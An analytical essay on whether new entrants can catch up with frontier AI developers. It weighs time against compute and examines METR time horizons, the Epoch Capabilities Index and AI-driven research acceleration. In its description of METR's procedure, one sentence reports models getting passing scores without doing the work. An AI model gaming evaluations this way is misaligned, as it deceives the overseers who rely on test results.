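# Catching up in advanced AI: whether time or compute limits new entrants

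## What the claim says and how to test it

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models. The *frontier* is the capability of the best of these models at a given date. It includes models that companies keep to themselves, so outsiders may see only part of it. A newcomer needs *compute*, the computing work used to train models, run experiments and serve customers, which analysts measure in operations, chips or the electric power the chips draw. It also needs months to get the chips, hire people, train a model and learn from what goes wrong, while the leaders keep working. Some people now think time is scarcer than chips, while others think compute still determines who can compete.

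The question became pressing for many governments in June 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. The government later lifted both restrictions, but by then many people abroad had started calling for models of their own.

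### The dispute

Three years earlier, Anthropic had argued to investors that time limits new entrants. *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (AIwire, 2023) relays a report by the news site TechCrunch on a pitch deck for the company's next funding round. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as powerful as those of the day, and expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy. It told investors that companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck was written to raise money, and this claim gave investors a reason to invest immediately. It is also unclear whether "anyone" included established rivals such as OpenAI or only newcomers.

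Andrew Curran (2026) quoted that sentence in *The Window Has Closed*, an essay he posted on X during the June cut-off, and put dates on it. He argued that a nation that wanted to be at the frontier had from February 2023 to February 2026 to get there, and that almost no one but Elon Musk's company xAI, which came close in 26 months, used that time. He thinks the window has closed because leading models now help to produce the next ones. He expects the other big labs to match Mythos, but thinks the race is over for those who never started. His evidence for the acceleration is mostly his own experience of using Fable, and he writes that benchmarks stopped mattering to him long ago. Part of his case concerns chips, since he expects the United States to ration advanced compute as it would uranium. Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, saw Fable as an incremental improvement. In a passage quoted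 in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), he assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year.

Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, by contrast, concluded in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that cleverness probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. He calls his evidence limited.

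Curran and Ho contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different competitors in mind. Ho writes mainly about Chinese labs and developers of open models, which have good researchers. They are *followers*, meaning developers that already build strong models but are some months behind the frontier. Curran writes about states that have money but no frontier lab. Such a state, or a new company in the same position, is an *entrant*, meaning it starts without a frontier model and tries to build one. Both papers could easily be right, with followers limited by a shortage of chips and entrants by a shortage of time.

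Making that precise requires a few more terms. *Training compute* is the compute used to produce a particular model, mostly in the final run. *Experiment compute* is used to work out what to do in that run, and according to Epoch AI it accounts for most of what AI labs spend on compute. A newcomer that budgets only for one big training run has therefore left out the larger expense. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a lab that learns to get the same model from half the operations doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. *Lag* is the number of months since the frontier reached the level of the follower's current best model.

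### Three claims under one word

When people say that time is the constraint, they may mean that some steps cannot be sped up, that the leaders keep improving while the newcomer builds, or that the chance to enter will soon end. Each claim needs its own evidence.

*Build time* is the calendar time from the decision to start until a trained model exists. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates something close to it, the interval between planning a model and deploying it, and finds that the interval grows with scale. A lab that can rent its chips waits almost no time for them. One that has to construct a data centre waits one to two years, and one that needs a new chip factory four to five. The strict version of the claim, that no amount of money can hurry these steps, is too strong for some of them: xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.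 Other waits are really queues for compute. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that the chip designer Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with chip and memory manufacturers which new entrants cannot replicate in a reasonable time. The sellers ration orders instead of raising prices until the queue disappears, so a newcomer with cash in hand still waits. (Some slogans about time have nothing to do with catching up. When Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that "time to power is what matters most", the subject is the return on investment in data centres.)

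The claim about lag would hold even if every step were quick. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, illustrates this with a scenario in which compute quadruples in a year. A lab that starts a year late can copy the leader's whole research path with an eighth of its own compute, whereas the leader needed half of its compute. But the late lab still reaches every milestone exactly a year after the leader did. To catch up, it has to go faster than the leader went, which is much harder. The model assumes particular growth rates, but the logic doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

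A *deadline* is a date after which catching up becomes much harder. Curran's February 2026 is one. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which sketches a project of roughly $500 billion for a coalition of countries outside the United States and China, describes a more specific one. Newcomers can now learn the leaders' methods by hiring their researchers, but the labs are dividing their staff into closed compartments, and AI systems inside the labs reduce the need for people to share what they know. The June restrictions show that a government can impose a deadline overnight and can also withdraw it.

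Anthropic's own position has shifted. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes Chinese labs as trailing closely. It says the United States and its allies might still lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon against the evasion of chip export controls and against *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The window that may close here is the leader's opportunity to shut others out. This doesn't refute the 2023 prediction, which was about the cycles after 2025/26, but it fits poorly with the idea that the lead would last without intervention. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the short window altogether, because that window depends on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within two years. Most deadlines of this kind depend on a similarly uncertain forecast.

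### A test for the binding constraint

An entrant usually lacks several inputs at once. Its *binding constraint* is the one of which a little more would bring it to the frontier soonest. A little more of any input makes hardly any visible difference, so it helps to imagine large changes and ask whether ten times the compute today or a frontier frozen for twelve months would bring the entrant to parity sooner. The entrant is short of compute if the extra compute would, and short of time if the freeze would. The extra compute has to be available today so that an entrant merely waiting for chips counts as short of compute.

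An invented example shows that the answer can differ. Suppose the frontier advances by one month's worth of progress each month and, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. Speed is then proportional to the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast.

The skilled lab is eight months behind the frontier and short of chips. It progresses at the same rate as the frontier, so if nothing changes, it stays eight months behind. With ten times the compute, it makes 3.2 months of progress each calendar month while the frontier makes one, so the gap shrinks by 2.2 months each month and closes in a little under four months. If the frontier instead stops advancing and the lab keeps its current chips, catching up takes eight months.

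The rich beginner has as many chips as the leader but has never trained a large model. Hiring, setup and debugging take it twelve months, and even ten times the compute would not speed them up. It then has a model as good as today's best and begins to improve at the same rate as the frontier. At that point it is twelve months behind, and it needs another five to six months to close the gap. If the frontier stands still instead, the beginner's first model matches it as soon as training is finished.

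| Time until parity | Ten times the compute today | Frontier frozen for twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled lab short of chips | just under 4 months | 8 months |
| Rich beginner | between 17 and 18 months | 12 months |

Both answers depend on the assumptions. If ten times the compute only doubled the skilled lab's speed, the two remedies would tie at eight months, and with any weaker response the freeze would win. If the beginner's preparations took eighteen months, the freeze would end six months before they were finished and leave the beginner permanently six months behind. Only the extra compute would let it catch up, after about 26 months. Under the test, the beginner would then count as short of compute, even though eighteen of those 26 months are build time that more chips can't shorten. Because the test only ranks two remedies of a fixed size, build time has to be examined separately.

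Putting compute and months on one scale has some theoretical support. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that continues its research in secret while the leader stands still. If we ignore knowledge that leaks from the leader, the time the follower needs depends on compute and lag only through a single ratio, so a smaller lag can stand in for more compute. This holds for a lab that already does research. During its year of preparation, the beginner has no research speed for the chips to multiply, so compute and lag are not interchangeable.

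### What counts as catching up

The example took catching up to mean *parity*, a model as good as the best one available. Two weaker standards are also in use. A *steady lag* means staying a few months behind without falling further back, and the skilled lab in the example already meets that standard. A *good-enough model* is one that can do a particular job, however far the frontier has moved on. The target is then fixed, as if the frontier had permanently stopped moving, so lag no longer matters. The lab needs only enough time to build the model and enough compute for a model of known size.

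The right standard depends on what the model is for. In an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman compares the frontier labs to makers of ever faster cars. Racing drivers care about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour, and people working on cybersecurity or some cutting-edge research might care about a similar difference in AI, but nearly everyone else can get by with much less than the best. Leicht rejects the middle standard for states. He argues that if the US government withholds the best models, a company that stays a few months behind the *visible* frontier doesn't help, and if it allows their sale, a country does better to import them. He allows that such followers have lesser uses, such as providing secure access in fields where the frontier doesn't matter. Winter-Levy and colleagues leave the question open and say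 the answer depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Parity is most valuable, but also hardest to reach, where progress is fast and the premium is large.

### The objection that there is no race

Many writers reject the idea that AI development is a race. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* both object to the idea of a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the fullest argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. Knowledge also leaks to competitors, so they tend to speed up when the leader does. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had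 a comparable model four months later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

If there is no finish line, the claim about a deadline loses much of its force, because there is no moment at which the leader has won and everyone else is too late. Build time is unaffected, because a data centre takes as long to construct whether or not anyone is racing. Lag also remains, though leaks shorten it. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint by the director of the Takshashila Institution, a public policy centre, describes AI as a moving horizon and its competitors as runners on an accelerating treadmill. That is a fair description of lag, even though the director denies that there is a race.

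Both pieces allow for one exception, AI that improves itself. According to the *Mint* column, the gains would have to compound disproportionately, faster than they leak to others, and without running into diminishing returns. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they would, and expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Curran's deadline depends on their being wrong about this. A deadline that comes from withheld chips needs no such assumption. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexample counts against them here, since they concede that leads in the lithography used to make advanced chips have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

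## How fast the frontier is moving

An entrant that needs two years to train its first model has to aim for where the frontier will be in two years, so it needs to estimate how fast the frontier is moving. Scores on individual *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are a poor basis for that estimate. Models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that this leaves no basis for a long-term trend line. Two measures avoid this problem. One tracks how long a task a model can complete, and the other puts dozens of benchmarks on a common scale.

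### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The first measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

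METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then equips a model with tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers go through suspicious runs to find cases where the model got a passing score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write it as

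p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and with b = 1 it is exactly a quarter of h. Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, comes out near that ratio. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours, and its 50% horizon is at least 16.

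A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, so the right comparison is a newly hired contractor, not someone who knows the project well.

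### The series and its doubling times

The table shows how far the 50% horizon has moved. The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026), and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high.

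| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
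| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | added to METR's chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The doubling time of this series depends on the starting year. METR gets 196 days from 2019 on, a little less than the familiar seven months. It gets 131 days from 2023 on, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days from 2024 on, with no interval given. Several estimates from 2026 are about four months, close to METR's fit from 2023 on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

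The 89-day figure is the least reliable of these because it covers the shortest period and depends on which tasks are in the test. METR got 109 days for the same period with its older set of 170 tasks. When it enlarged the set to 228, its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 it tested fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new set an improvement, but the difference between 89 and 109 days is too uncertain for an entrant to base a budget on.

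Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not be equally hard. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for a model than tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range after GPT-4, so a trend that includes that period could make progress look faster than it is.

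One way to check is to use only models above the easy stretch. Lee puts o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. From there to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, the doubling time would be 4.8 months; at the top, 66 hours, it would be about two months. These figures leave out the uncertainty about o1, but they suggest that the recent doubling time is shorter than seven months and that the easy stretch doesn't explain the difference. They are too imprecise to show whether the doubling time is three months or four.

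### Beyond sixteen hours

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as telling readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

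Some estimates are higher. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, in a chart that Naam reproduces. Todd inferred this from a capability index that Anthropic keeps for its own models. His estimate extrapolates the trend, so it isn't evidence that the trend has continued.

METR responded with longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that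 call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. The doubling times describe that kind of work. It is much less clear how fast the frontier is moving in choosing a research direction, which also matters to an entrant that wants to do its own research.

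### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI starts from a table of models and their scores on dozens of benchmarks. The table is full of gaps, because hardly any model has taken every test. Epoch assigns each model an unknown capability C, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty D and steepness a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

It then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. This lets it compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 even if the two share no test, as long as other models link the tests they took. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by assigning fixed scores to two reference models, one of which is GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167.

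In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis with data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So the index has climbed at a steady rate while the time horizon kept doubling. These trends are compatible because METR and Epoch use the same curve. Epoch's formula becomes METR's if we replace C with the logarithm of the horizon and D with the logarithm of the task length, so a fixed number of points should correspond to a fixed number of doublings.

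Growth in the ECI roughly matches both of the usual doubling times for METR's time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has risen by 15 points a year since April 2024, which implies a doubling every four months. Before then, it rose by about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling every seven and a half months. The two measures are not fully independent, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured. Still, the speed-up around 2024 appears in a broad set of benchmarks, not just in METR's own tasks.

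All of these rates are open to an objection from Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a scale, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down has no definite answer. Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem. The objection matters less for estimates of lag, which need only a ranking. To say that a follower is eight months behind, we need to know when the frontier passed the follower's level, but not how large the steps in between were.

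### Benchmarks that lasted months

Individual benchmarks show the same movement in a cruder form. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By the foundation's figures, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra 63% in September. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted somewhat longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, when, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, Epoch AI declared the set saturated. (Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.)

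An entrant can't use such a score as its target. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 was far above the frontier in March 2026 but below it six months later. A saturated test is also useless for extrapolation. Scores level off near 100% because there is nothing left to get right, which makes the frontier seem to stall, and projecting the earlier steep climb would soon give more than 100%.

Comparisons can also go wrong because the result depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages its tools and memory. On the day it scored 63%, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a second harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing the July result with the 99.9% therefore measures a change in software as well as a change in model. METR's horizon estimates also depend on the harness. When METR switched harnesses, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5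 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Most such differences were within the noise. But with a doubling time of four months, the frontier takes about seven weeks to gain as much as Sonnet 4.5 seemed to gain from the switch.

AI may be improving faster in cybersecurity than in general. In the May 2026 analysis that estimated a 4.2-month doubling time for METR's 80% horizon, recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tasks. A government that wants a frontier model mainly for cyber defence should probably expect the cyber frontier to advance at least as fast as the general one.

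### Has the pace changed again?

Since November 2026, most of the argument about acceleration has been about Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), caused a good deal of alarm. Luisa Rodriguez summarises the finding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the development of better AI). Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

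A main piece of evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, which covers every model the company has built, including three that are better than anything the public has seen. The index's trend line becomes about 1.9 times as steep around October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that on the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment that redraws the graph several ways, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. There are too few points to tell clearly whether the slope alone changed or there was also a jump, but the rate increases in both cases.

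Anthropic's acceleration does not necessarily mean that the whole frontier sped up. Naam points out that much of that acceleration in the public record came from catching up with rivals, which requires a company to move faster than the frontier for a while. The ECI supports him. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year, barely above the earlier trend. If the whole frontier had doubled its speed in October 2025, the score should have risen by nearly 30. Some doubt remains because unreleased models belong to the frontier but are missing from Epoch's table. If companies now hold back stronger models than they used to, the public index understates the frontier's speed.

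The cause of the change is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Rodriguez reports that METR considered the extra computing power as an explanation and ruled it out. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. For an entrant's planning, I'd treat 15 points a year as the measured speed of the frontier and double that as a serious possibility, though the evidence for the higher speed is partly secret and comes from a single company.

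### What the sceptics have shown

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks people read far too much into METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he stresses that it shows 50% success on software tasks, whereas the main weakness of these systems is reliability. He is right that the 50% figure is a poor guide to reliable work. If the curve for Claude Mythos Preview kept its shape up to 99% success, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% would mean about ten minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

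Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the measured time horizon more than it slows its growth. METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons. If the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it reaches any given length eight months later. An entrant that needs 80% reliability therefore has a shorter horizon to match, but one that grows about as fast.

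In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that a computer can score every one of METR's tasks, that none involves working with others, and that few penalize mistakes, limits METR had itself acknowledged. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people were all three times too slow, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. This can't be ruled out, because only five of the 31 tasks at the long end were timed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, at areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different absolute levels, though with less robust data.

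Naam's evidence is the most direct because it comes from real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

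OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, the length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

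Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% are compatible. A METR-style curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about a quarter of an hour. On that curve, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a quarter on METR's tasks. In real research, a task's length predicts success less well than it does on METR's tasks, and the kind of task matters more. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the company's activity figures don't establish that science itself is going faster.

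I think the sceptics have the better argument about how capable the models are. A model with a 16-hour horizon is much less useful at work than you would expect from that number, and an entrant that only wants a good-enough model for some job should test it on that job. The sceptics have a weaker case about how fast the models are improving, at least up to the autumn of 2026.

### A target 24 months away

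Suppose an entrant needs 24 months to go from deciding to build a model to finishing it. If it copies the specifications of today's best model and everything goes to plan, it will be 24 months behind when it finishes, whichever yardstick we use. The yardsticks measure how much ability that gap represents. The last column of the table starts from 16 hours and converts the result into working time at 2,000 hours a year.

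| Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in 24 months | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11-fold | one working month |
| 4 months | 64-fold | six working months |
| 89 days | almost 300-fold | more than two working years |

On the ECI, the frontier rises by 28 to 30 points over the same period, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By the five-point rule, this is between five and a half and six doublings, so it fits the middle row best. All the lengths in the last column are far beyond what METR can currently test, and they describe clean, checkable tasks. I would use them to compare the three assumptions, not to forecast what models will do.

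An entrant that plans around a row that is too slow will finish months behind the frontier. Suppose it expects a doubling every seven months and takes two years to build a model with 11 times today's horizon. If the frontier doubles every four months instead, it passes that level after about 14 months, and the new model comes out ten months behind. If it doubles every 89 days, it gets there after ten months, and the model is 14 months behind. On the index measure, the frontier would rise by 58 points over the two years instead of 30 if all of it moved at the 29 points a year that dprkay estimates from Anthropic's recent models. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch's.

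The frontier could also move more slowly than projected. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Most of the entrant's 24 months would fall in that period. Neither the ECI up to September 2026 nor METR's horizons show a slowdown so far, but one could begin within two years. If the ECI rose by 15 points in the first year and by about 8, its old pace, in the second, the frontier would gain about 23 points instead of 30. An entrant that planned for a gain of 23 points would finish about half a year behind if the frontier gained 30.

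## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

The estimates so far assume that the frontier's speed does not depend on the models. Curran argues that the window for new entrants is closed because it does depend on them, and whoever has the best models also improves them fastest. If he is right, an entrant that works as hard as the leader once did will still not catch up.

### The loop

A lab trains a better model. Its researchers use it to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so they get more research done each month. That research yields better training methods, and the next model is ready sooner than it otherwise would be. The lab then repeats the process with this better model.

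Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI does AI research, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further improvement takes more work. If better models add research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If the two effects cancel out, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the problems get harder faster than research capacity grows, progress slows down, even in a lab where AI does nearly all the research.

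### A constant lag and a growing ratio

If a follower stays six months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader's models are 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower's, both now and in five years.

Now suppose that growth accelerates towards some date T, so that the leader's capability at time t is

C(t) = k / (T − t)

where k is a constant. Twelve months before T, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. The follower stands where the leader stood six months ago, so its capability is k / (T − t + 6). Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1 + 6/(T − t), with time in months.

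| Months before T | Ratio with steady doubling every four months | Ratio with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 7 |

The follower stays the same length of time behind the leader, but the gap in capability between their models still grows. This gap matters most to a government that fears an attacker with a better model, because it has to defend itself with whatever model it has when the attack comes.

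The formula can't hold all the way, since it makes capability infinite at T. At some point the leader runs short of chips, power or ideas. If it then levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the ratio falls back to one. Acceleration therefore makes a lead bigger for a while. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use those months to shut the follower out, or the lag itself would have to grow. (The ratios also depend on how we measure capability, which was Lewis's objection to all such rates. The lag doesn't.)

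### Would the lag stay at six months?

In this formula, the feedback loop alone leaves the lag constant. A follower that reaches the leader's level of six months ago also has the research tools the leader had then, so with the same chips and skill it goes through the same steps six months later.

Access to tools can change that. Suppose a leader's models become good enough to double its research speed when a follower is six months behind. If the follower doubles its speed once its own models are equally good, it is still six months behind a year later. If it never speeds up, it is nine months behind after a year and falls another half month behind each month after that. But if the leader sells its models to everyone and the follower speeds up on the same day, the lag shrinks to three months, because the follower does the same research in half the time.

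So the same speed-up could halve an entrant's lag or make it grow without limit. The outcome depends on how large the speed-up is, how much of it requires chips, and who can use the tools.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed published figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

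A test that Anthropic repeats with every release is easier to interpret. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't translate into faster training of real models. But comparing models on the same task is still fair, and it shows a large improvement at work with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

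Claude is much weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

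In September 2026 Anthropic combined such evidence in a prototype R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it at AL5. About 30,000 agents, copies of the model working through tasks on their own, were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

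The jump from 1% to 26% partly reflects where the threshold lies. If Claude goes from doing most of a task under close direction to doing most of it under light supervision, the task moves from AL3 to AL4 and the index counts it in full. No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

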